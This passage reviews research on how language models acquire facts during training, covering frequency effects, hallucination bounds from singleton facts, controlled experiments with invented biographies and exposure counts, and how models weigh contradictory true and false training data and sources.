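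The 2023 experiment found that models keep the memorised capital more often when their training text mentions the country frequently. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated this frequency from how common a country's name is in general English text. They found a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models, but none in two of the larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

They suggest two reasons. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the Pythia models, so they may have learned facts about even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly. Alternatively, the frequencies in general English may not match those in Qwen3's training text. A simpler explanation may be that the two models rarely gave the memorised capital in the standard question format. In one test they did so in only 0.0 and 2.1 per cent of cases, which leaves almost nothing for frequency to affect. The rate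 was about 95 per cent when the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country.

No frequency effect in the study was nearly as large as that swing. A second copy of the false statement made every Pythia model favour the false capital in 85 to 97 per cent of cases. Models of 1.4 billion weights or more could name most capitals correctly when the prompt did not contradict them, so they had not lost the fact. They may have been following the prompt, as in the experiments of the previous section. How often a model favours a false statement in the prompt is therefore a poor measure of how well it has learned a fact, at least when the question takes only one form.

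Gottesman and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency using actual counts from the training text. They gave their largest model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". The model repeated the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely occurred together. It also did so more often on facts it had switched between getting right and wrong during training. Frequency seems to make a fact somewhat harder to override with a false prompt, though the wording of the prompt can easily have a larger effect.

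### Facts that occur only once

Some facts are so rare that many of them never appear in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must make errors on such facts even if its training text is entirely true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. It uses the singleton rate *s*, the share of training statements whose subject occurs only once. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

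$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers per question, *N* is the number of training statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Then *s* is 0.20. The second term is 0.005, because there are 364 wrong dates for each person, and the third, which depends on the size of the corpus, is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to *s*, here about 20 per cent, so the bound is nearly exact. The bound is useless for a small corpus, because with 1,000 statements the third term alone is about 2.4 and the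 bound falls below zero.

The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear only once in the text, and Alan Turing used this kind of rate to estimate the chance that the next statement is about someone new. If the rate is a fifth, that chance is also about a fifth. A model that fits the text well gives dates for new people about as often as the text does, but it can only guess them, and a guess is right one time in 365. The model may have memorised the dates of people it read about once, so its errors are not necessarily about them.

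A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list, but it would no longer be calibrated in the proof's sense. The proof also requires that the unseen facts be unpredictable. *Innovation* (2026) describes the main version of this assumption, which is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training text. Birthdays come close to meeting this assumption, but a person's birthplace is easier to predict because their name is often a clue to their country.

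Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of published articles usually occur more than once in training text, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Yet Smith and colleagues could not verify 42 per cent of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at all. The singleton argument can't explain most of those errors, but the limited capacity of a small model might.

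The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors. A wrong birthday that occurs 100 times is not a singleton, and the bound does not cover it. Kalai and colleagues discuss such cases as "garbage in, garbage out" and expect them to raise error rates further, but do not analyse them formally.

### Frequency and truth rise together

Nearly all the facts in these studies are true. Researchers took them from quiz collections, Wikipedia and the related database Wikidata, and scored each model on whether it gave the true answer. For such facts, the true answer is usually also the most common one in the training text. Frequent facts also tend to appear in more wordings, in more kinds of source and alongside other facts that support them. A model that copies the most common answer and a model that somehow favours the truth could therefore show the same rise in accuracy with frequency.

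The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues shows that the documents mentioning Dante and Florence matter, but not which of their properties does. When the researchers deleted these documents, they removed the repetitions, the variety of wording and the supporting evidence together.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, offer a partial answer. They studied 32 models from the BERT family, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. Instead of retraining the models, they drew a diagram of what they assumed to influence a prediction, then estimated the effect of one factor while holding the relevant others constant. They did this for three properties of the training text:

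- Whether the exact sentence occurred in it changed the predictions of BERT-base, a standard model of the family, by about 3 percentage points.
- Which answer occurred most often with the wording, such as "is the capital of", changed them by about 12 points, regardless of the subject.
- Which answer occurred most often with the subject changed them by about 19 points, regardless of what the sentence said about the two.

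To estimate the last of these effects, they included sentences for which the frequent answer is probably wrong. Paris and France occur together very often, and in one of their examples a model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". Chicago is the place that occurs most often with Barack Obama in the training text, so a model that relies on this count would wrongly give it as his birthplace. Frequency can thus make a model more likely to give an answer whether or not the answer is true.

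This also casts doubt on what the recall curves measure. A model could answer "Florence" because it has learned where Dante was born, or because Florence is the city that most often appears near Dante's name. Most of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted would strengthen the association between the two names without stating where Dante was born.

Elazar and colleagues warn that their estimates could be biased if the diagram leaves out something that affects both the counts and the predictions. Their models are also far smaller than current ones and complete sentences in a different way. Most importantly, Obama and Chicago can often appear together in a text without any claim that he was born there. The study separates frequency from truth, but it does not test the effect of repeating a false claim. Testing that requires either falsehoods that are already common or training text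 in which researchers set the number of exposures.

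## Controlled training: how many exposures a fact needs

Counting how often a fact occurs in natural text can't isolate the effect of repetition from everything else that makes the fact well known. Researchers can instead invent facts about people, places or events that don't exist, decide how often each fact appears, and train a model on the resulting text. Since no other text mentions these facts, whatever the model learns about them comes from the exposures the researchers chose.

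### Biographies of imaginary people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a program to invent 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking every sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, and studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

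Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model, with 124 million weights, only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learned what a question looks like. Finally, they tested it with questions about the other half, for whom its training had included only the biographies.

When each person had a single biography, the model read it hundreds of times and learned the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to one of the six details, it predicted the next token correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions. A model more than five times as large also failed, after 1,350 exposures to each person. Varying the text made a large difference:

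| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in varying order | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained probes to read a person's details from the model's activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the probe could hardly identify the employer until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the person's birthday, university and major together, and a question that gives only a name doesn't supply those cues. The model did better on birth dates (33 per cent), which always came straight after the name. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe could identify the employer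 as soon as the name had appeared.

Not every fact has to appear in varied forms, because varied biographies of some people helped the model answer questions about people with only one biography. Moving the questions about half of the people into pretraining also helped, raising accuracy on questions about the other half to 86.6 per cent.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows that a model can store facts but still have to learn separately how people ask for them, and that a few examples can be enough to teach it. A model that had read facts only as statements produced almost none of them when asked for them with a list (0 per cent) or a statement ending in a colon (2.4 per cent). The researchers then wrote 5 per cent of the facts, none of them among those tested, in five other request forms. Recall of the tested facts rose to 38 and 72 per cent. When they reworded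 the same 5 per cent as ordinary statements instead, recall reached only 0.3 and 6.2 per cent, although the model had stored the facts in both cases.

### What kind of variety helps

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied the effect of context variety in a toy setting, with 100 pairs of tokens as the facts and ten patterns of filler tokens as the contexts. Each pair appeared about equally often in every run, but the number of contexts it appeared in ranged from one to nine. More contexts slowed learning, because the model took longer to learn which tokens belonged to the fact. With only one or two contexts, the model recalled the pairs almost perfectly in those contexts but could fail in new ones, and more training did not fix this. The failure was severe when the position of the facts varied between contexts, but when the position was fixed, too little variety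 only slightly delayed learning.

The best amount of variety depended on how long training lasted. After about 3,000 steps, an intermediate amount gave the best recall in new contexts. By 16,000 steps, the models trained with the most variety had caught up.

Experiments on larger models had given conflicting results on whether rewording helps. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trace the conflict to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They continued the training of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 36 research papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in its original training text. With small batches, repeating a document word for word helped for about 20 exposures, after which the 7-billion-weight model overfitted and its performance fell sharply.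 Rotating through nine paraphrases extended the gains to about 40 exposures. With large batches, each adjustment also reflects a lot of unrelated text, which prevents the sharp fall, and the paraphrases added little.

Explaining the same material in a new way helped more than rewording it. Lee and colleagues had a language model write a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page about each document. They kept the amount of text about each document constant, so the explanations replaced copies and paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the 7-billion-weight model answered correctly after training with large batches.

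| Text about the document | Facts stated in it | Inferences from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original only | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Original, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Explanations only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The explanations contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did, so the gain doesn't come from extra copies of the answers. But part of the ranking reverses when the models are compared by surprisal. The model that read only explanations gave the documents' own phrases a lower probability than the model that read only the originals did. Judged by surprisal alone, plain repetition would have seemed to teach the stated facts better.

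*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a similar split in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Models that had learned a fact from one repeated statement often gave roughly the right answer to a question that applied the fact or combined it with another, but their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. By contrast, exact and reworded repetition seem to raise people's truth ratings about equally.

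### From ten exposures to a thousand

In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. A random choice from 300 universities takes about 8.2 bits, and all of a person's details together take 47.6. Their models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100.

The information about the 100,000 imaginary people, including their names, amounts to about 5.8 million bits. A model with a little over 3 million weights can store it after 1,000 exposures, but with only 100 exposures a model would need about twice as many weights. At the 1,000-exposure rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

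A model can store a fact in this sense and still be unable to answer questions about it. Models that read the same biography 1,000 times stored nearly as many bits as models that read 1,000 different versions of it, but the earlier experiments had shown that models trained on a single version could hardly use what they had stored.

These models were trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" text for every useful one, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3, compared with a model given 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. A website's name at the top of its pages could have the same effect, so exposures in a recognisable source may be more effective than the same number scattered through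 anonymous text.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, varied the number of exposures within a single training run. Biographies of imaginary people appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. When the training text contained only biographies, recall at the end of training rose most steeply at about two to four exposures. When biographies made up 7 per cent of a billion tokens of web text, a model of similar size rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. The test was easy because it used a sentence form from the training text, cut off just before the answer, and scored only the answer's first token.

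The number of exposures needed also depends on technical choices unrelated to the facts. Lu and Zhang trained some models with 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less computing power than the usual 16-bit arithmetic but is less precise. These models needed 1.32 times as many exposures in the biographies and 1.52 times as many in the web text, although their average loss on new text was at most about 2 per cent higher. Rare facts make up so little of the text that a model can learn them noticeably more slowly without much change in its average loss.

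Other experiments give different numbers. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights answered multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that when fact-rich text is a small share of the training data, a model learns almost nothing from it until the facts' frequency passes a threshold that depends on the model's size. *Hubble* (2025) compared corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens and found that the same number of inserted copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus. A count of exposures therefore means little without the size of the model, the amount of other text and the form of the test.

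### What happens between exposures

Researchers have to measure a model's probabilities throughout training to see what a single exposure does. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. In one condition, a passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. In another, each of the ten appearances was worded differently, and in a third, the passage appeared only once.

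The test sentences were of three kinds: sentences copied from the passages, rewordings of these, and sentences that combined information from several places in a passage. Within a few training steps of each exposure, the probability the model assigned to the right ending jumped. It then fell as the model trained on other text, but usually not to its earlier level, so the next jump started higher. The jumps were largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined information, and they were larger in the 7-billion-weight model than in the 1-billion one. A model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion.

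Identical copies produced larger jumps than reworded ones, even on the reworded test sentences, but the models forgot them somewhat faster. The two conditions had reached similar levels by the end of the measurements, about a thousand steps after the last exposure. For the most extensively trained model, reworded text had no advantage on reworded sentences, and the model forgot combined information slightly faster after training on reworded text.

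The remaining share of the gain fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so forgetting was fast at first and then slower, as it was for the people Henderson and colleagues followed for a month. But the causes may differ. A model's weights don't change without training, so it forgets only when training on other text overwrites what it learned.

If the line continues downwards, each gain eventually disappears. Chang and colleagues infer that gains can add up only if the fact recurs before this happens, however long training lasts. They call the longest interval that still lets gains add up the learnability threshold, and suggest that rare facts recur at longer intervals than this. They estimated the threshold by extending fitted lines, so its exact value is uncertain. Reducing the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made it dozens of times shorter, measured in training tokens.

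The spacing of exposures matters as well as their number. *When to Review* (2026) schedules training examples using a method from SuperMemo, a flashcard program that brings back a card sooner if the learner struggled with it. The model's surprisal on each example was used to judge how well it remembered that example. Compared with training only on new text, this schedule preserved older knowledge without reducing what the models learned from the new text.

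Exposures may also count for little if they come too early. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models from scratch on imaginary biographies and tested each person's facts in sentence forms that the model had not seen for that person. Learning went through three stages:

- The model quickly learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is.
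- Its performance then stopped improving, at the level of a perfect guesser who knows these statistics but nothing about any individual.
- Finally, it began to connect people with their own details.

The middle stage lasted almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the model was learning which parts of a sentence to use, in particular to use the name when predicting a detail. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed this by giving a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and found that the plateau disappeared. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, because the model could learn this from the frequent people and then apply it to the rest. But too much imbalance caused overfitting and left too few exposures for rare people.

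As the models learned facts about the people in their training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it. When they were then trained on new people, their performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while they had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

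### The model's curve and the human curve

People's truth ratings rise most the second time they encounter a claim and change little after about nine exposures. A model trained on web text may need ten or more exposures to a fact before it can answer questions about it at all, and it can keep improving over hundreds. Part of this difference arises because researchers measure people and models in different ways.

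Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure raised the log probability of the right answer more than later ones did. On that measure, the model's curve starts steeply, as the human curve does. A recall test can miss these early gains. Suppose the odds of the right answer start at 1 to 1,000 and each exposure doubles them, net of forgetting. The probability is about 3 per cent after five exposures and just over 50 per cent after ten. If one wrong answer has all the remaining probability, a model using greedy decoding fails after nine exposures and succeeds after ten, even though each exposure raised the log odds by the same amount.

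The scoring does not explain everything, because Zucchet and colleagues measured loss, which registers small changes in probability, and their models still went through a long period with almost no progress. But those models had to learn how to recall facts at all. Chang and colleagues started with models already trained on at least 170 billion tokens, so their setup is closer to an adult reading a piece of trivia.

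The two tests also differ in how well they detect small effects. People rate unfamiliar trivia near the middle of the scale, so a small shift in either direction shows up in the ratings. A model that has read nothing about Anya Briar Forger has to produce the right university out of 300, so a small shift toward the right answer doesn't show. People might also appear to learn slowly on such a test. Someone who has read once that basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925 may find the sentence more believable a week later and still be unable to name the year.

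The facts tested in people and models also differ. People may know something about the subject of a piece of trivia, but an invented biography has no rival answer in the training text, and nothing in the model's earlier knowledge contradicts it. Frequency matching predicts a probability of 1 for such an answer. The controlled experiments show how slowly training can approach that value, so frequency matching describes the final probability but explains little about how quickly training reaches it. Rival claims in the training text would also change the final probability.

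The comparison would be fairer if the model judged a statement instead of completing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trains a model on reworded sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, then tests whether the model can produce the answer, confirm a correct one and reject an incorrect one. Varying the number of exposures in this experiment would give separate curves for recall and for judgment.

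Sutradhar and Roger come close to this, using 40 false facts and Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Their measure of belief in the facts was 0.08 after training on one document per fact, 0.28 after 100 and 0.32 after 500. This curve flattens, as the human one does, but over hundreds of documents. It has no score for zero documents, so it can't show whether the first document had the largest effect.

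## Controlled training: when the data contradict each other

Each imaginary person in the previous section had only one birthday, but many questions on the web have competing answers. A model trained on them has to divide its probability among those answers. Frequency matching predicts that each answer's probability will equal its share of the text. Researchers can test this by writing training text that answers the same question both truly and falsely, in known proportions. If the model gives the true answer a higher probability than its share of the text, something other than frequency must be raising it.

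In the most detailed test of this kind, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems and their solutions alone. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. A program wrote both solutions in the same format, so the models couldn't use style to tell which was right.

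The errors were either random or coherent. Random errors differed unpredictably from problem to problem. For example, a wrong solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. Coherent errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c* instead of *ab* + *ac*.

### Counting every possible wrong answer

The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates a model's preference for the truth when the errors vary. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, the average in this corpus. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions contain a random error gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The correct solution is then 12 times as likely as any single wrong one, although the model gives correct solutions only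 half of the total probability, which matches their share of the corpus. With *N* possible errors, the ratio is *N* to 1, so a larger *N* makes the model look more truthful.

Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have written:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{false}_i)}$$

Under frequency matching, this summed share is 50 per cent for any *N*. It is also 50 per cent if the model memorises which error appeared with each problem, because that error then gets the entire other half.

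The table gives the results in per cent. The second and third columns compare the correct solution only with the one wrong solution that was in the corpus. The second gives the correct solution's share of their combined probability, and the third gives the proportion of problems on which the correct solution scored higher.

| Model size (weights) | Random errors: summed share | Random errors: share against one error | Random errors: problems won against one error | Coherent errors: summed share |
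|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

Against random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent, nine points more than frequency matching predicts. In the two comparisons with a single error, the advantage was 28 and 37 points, three to four times as large.

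The smaller models' low summed shares don't show that they preferred errors, because a model that has not learned the mathematics well gives some probability to wrong solutions that were not in its training data. In a related arithmetic corpus with no errors, the correct answer's summed share was 99.7 per cent in the 86-million-weight model but only 64.1 per cent in the smallest one. A small preference for correct answers could therefore go unnoticed in the smaller models.

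Krestnikov repeated the test with a corpus in which the correct and wrong solutions belonged to different problems. The 86-million-weight model's result for the correct solution was 59.4 per cent, almost the same as before. This time the advantage already appeared at 12 million weights (57.6 per cent).

### Errors that follow a rule

Coherent errors have only one wrong solution per problem, so there are no probabilities of different wrong solutions to add up. The correct solution's share was slightly below 50 per cent at every size, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and a model tends to give shorter texts more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. The models gave the true rule and the false rule roughly equal probability, as frequency matching predicts.

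To find out what makes the difference, Krestnikov changed how the program chose the wrong answer. Each arithmetic problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In one corpus the program picked one at random, while in another the last digit of a number in the problem determined the choice. If that number ended in 4, for example, the wrong answer might always be 3 too high. A model could learn this pattern and predict the wrong answer to a new problem. The table gives the correct answer's summed share, in per cent, on problems the models had not seen in training.

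| Choice of wrong answer | 418 million weights | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Set by one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| No errors in the corpus | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6 and 49.2 per cent. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the models never learned the pattern, and the correct answer kept an advantage similar to the one it had against random errors. The correct answer's advantage therefore seems to depend on whether the model can learn to predict the wrong answer.

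It is less clear why the share fell below 50 per cent when one digit determined the error. In the 474-million-weight model, the correct answer had roughly 43 per cent of the probability, the wrong answer determined by that digit had 24 per cent, and the other wrong answers shared the remaining third. The model may have learned the arithmetic less well from this corpus, which did not contain the same problems as the random one. Krestnikov had deleted the weights, so could not check this.

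The correct answer did beat one coherent error, a false rule that shifted the result of the first multiplication in a problem by a fixed amount and left the other steps correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million weights and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million, although there was only one wrong answer and the lengths matched. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the correct steps in the same solutions taught the model arithmetic that conflicted with the false first step.

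This idea also fits the results for some coherent-error problems that included steps checking the result against another type of task. The models preferred the correct solution in 60 to 71 per cent of these pairs, compared with 47 to 51 per cent without the checks. A false rule may do well only if the text contains little that contradicts it. However, Krestnikov did not measure the summed share for the problems with checks.

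### The withdrawn compression explanation

The first version of the paper attributed the advantage of correct answers to compression. A model that predicts text well can be used to store that text in fewer bits. One rule generates all the correct answers, so they take few bits to store, whereas random errors have to be stored one by one. A coherent false rule takes as few bits as the true one, so correct answers should have no advantage over answers that follow it. If this explanation is right, the advantage of correct answers should grow as the false system becomes more complex.

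Krestnikov tested this by increasing the number of false rules and choosing one of them at random for each problem. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 47 per cent of pairs with one false rule, 79 per cent with two and 90 per cent with ten. This is not strong support, because the extra rules only divided the false answers' probability among more alternatives. The summed share was 47.9 per cent with one rule, 47.8 per cent with two and 38.7 per cent with ten.

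A second experiment used a single false rule that added an amount from a table to the first product. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, with more entries making the rule more complex. In models with 86 million weights, as the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent against all the wrong answers the table allowed. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference depends on the complexity of the false system, and now treats compression as a possible interpretation, since the experiments do not measure it.

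### When falsehoods are in the majority

On the web, a wrong answer may be more common than the right one. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million weights on corpora in which each correct solution competed with one, two or four random errors. The table compares the correct solution's summed share with its share of the training text.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share of the training text | Summed share | Summed share, equal lengths only |
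|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The correct solution became less probable as the proportion of errors rose, but its probability always exceeded its share of the training solutions. With four wrong solutions for each correct one, the correct solution had about 36 per cent of the probability. If the remaining 64 per cent were divided equally among the four errors in the corpus, each would have 16 per cent, less than half as much as the correct solution. A model using greedy decoding could then still answer correctly, although 80 per cent of the solutions in its training data were wrong.

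Coherent errors, by contrast, all raise the probability of the same false answer. When they made up 60 per cent of the solutions, the smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs. With 70 per cent coherent errors, this rose to 85 per cent of pairs, and with 80 per cent, to 90. If the model had matched the training frequencies perfectly, the figure would have been 100 per cent in all three cases, because the false solution was always the more common one.

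The kind of error also affected the answers that models wrote. After training on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the 86-million-weight models solved 52.8 per cent of 500 test problems when the errors were random and 35.5 per cent when they were coherent. Part of this gap comes from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Random errors split their probability, so each one is less likely to be picked.

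To test whether the results hold for ordinary text, Krestnikov altered the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of real and altered text, the models assigned the real version a higher probability in 46 to 49 per cent of 2,000 new pairs, no more often than chance.

In the random version, which replaced each name with any other name of the same kind, the real paragraph won about 70 per cent of the time. But it would win nearly every comparison even with a model that only matched frequencies, so this result doesn't show whether the model prefers truth. The summed share can't show this either. Even for paragraphs with a single name, it requires adding up some 2,800 alternatives, and a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the real name only 5.6 per cent of the total.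 The advantage of truth over random errors has therefore been shown only for mathematics.

### Contradicting what a model already knows

Krestnikov's models learned the true and false answers together. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) instead took trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and trained them further on text about 52 well-known facts. Many of the facts came from a collection used in psychological research on the illusory truth effect. Each fact had one false version, such as that ice hockey players hit a ball. Both versions appeared in the style of news, forums, social media, encyclopaedias and academic writing.

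When 10 per cent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the text was false, and to more than 55 per cent when 90 or 100 per cent was. Typically a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Excluding these, roughly a tenth of answers were false when 10 per cent of the text was false, and somewhat under half when 50 per cent was. The models thus came close to matching the frequency of false statements in the new text, despite their earlier training. However, the new text covered only these 52 facts, so it repeated each one far more intensively than an ordinary update would.

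Churina and colleagues also report that a model's preference for an answer often stayed the same for a long time and then flipped abruptly. They compare this to the illusory truth effect, though they present the analogy as motivation, not as a claim that the two are equivalent. People's truth ratings, by contrast, rise fastest at the start. The abruptness may come from the measure, which records only which of two answers is more probable and so can hide a gradual change.

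The order of the contradictory texts matters too. In *The Future of Facts*, eight models first learned invented facts and then trained on the same sentences with a different answer. Afterwards they produced only the new answer, but when asked whether a given answer was correct, they often accepted both the old and the new. The second set of texts contained no statement that the first answer was wrong.

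A recall test would therefore suggest that the new claim had replaced the old one, but a truth judgment would suggest that the model still accepted both. A false answer to a direct question also doesn't show how far a model will act on that answer, as Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* for models trained on false claims about capital cities.

### Style and source

In all these experiments, the true and false answers appeared in similar kinds of text, but on the web they often don't. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn more from some kinds of text than from others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, including a birth date, university and employer. One set appeared in five biographies written in one style, and the other in five written in another style.

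After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on this text, the researchers counted how often it gave the details from one style a higher probability than those from the other. Both sets of details were equally frequent and each detail had only one competing alternative, so the rate would be 50 per cent if style had no effect. Details in newspaper style were more probable in 63.9 per cent of the comparisons with novels and 60.7 per cent of those with social media. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. Details from correctly spelled text were more probable than those from text with spelling mistakes in 59.5 per cent of comparisons.

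These preferences are modest, but they also appeared in another English model and two Chinese ones. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Newspapers were also preferred to novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel (64.8 per cent), so the preference for newspapers did not arise simply because the test sentences sounded like newspaper text.

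A model cannot check whether newspapers are accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that it instead learns which features mark text that agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to made-up newspapers in two groups, A and B. For some people, additional biographies without a named source supported group A's version more often than group B's, by up to nine to one. For other people, the training data contained only one biography from each group, so neither version had a majority.

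When the two groups had equal support for their claims about the first set of people, the model showed almost no preference between their claims about the second set. As group A's support in the first set grew, the model increasingly favoured its claims about the second set as well. The same effect appeared when the groups differed only in whether an issue number was above or below 1,000. The model had apparently learned which sources usually agreed with the majority and applied this to claims that had no majority.

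The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the other biographies supported both styles equally, and reversed it when they supported the novels nine to one. These results show that agreement with other text can produce or undo such a preference during fine-tuning. They don't prove that the original preference arose this way during pretraining, which Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test.

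The majority in this experiment consisted of reworded copies of the same details. A source could therefore gain influence because many pages had copied its claims without checking them. People also have trouble telling copies from independent reports.

Sources can also affect how a model learns from later text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias began with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers about that alias elsewhere in the training text, while those with the second tag never did.

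The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions about them. It later answered questions about these aliases more accurately if their definitions had the first tag. This difference disappeared when the two tags had been equally reliable in the first stage. When the first tag had been right 95 per cent of the time and the second wrong 95 per cent of the time, the tag on a definition influenced the answers more than the definition's agreement with the other text about that alias did.

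The training loss was almost the same for definitions with either tag, so the model had learned to predict both kinds about equally well. But it used one kind more when answering questions, which resembles the difference between recall and endorsement.

The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with about a billion weights or more. It weakened with larger batches, though overall performance fell too. Developers use large batches in pretraining, so the effect may be weaker there. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a new, third tag than on those with the reliable one. Perhaps it had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this result.

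### Why a model might keep track of truth

A model can use one statement in a document to estimate how reliable the next is, even without information about the source. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

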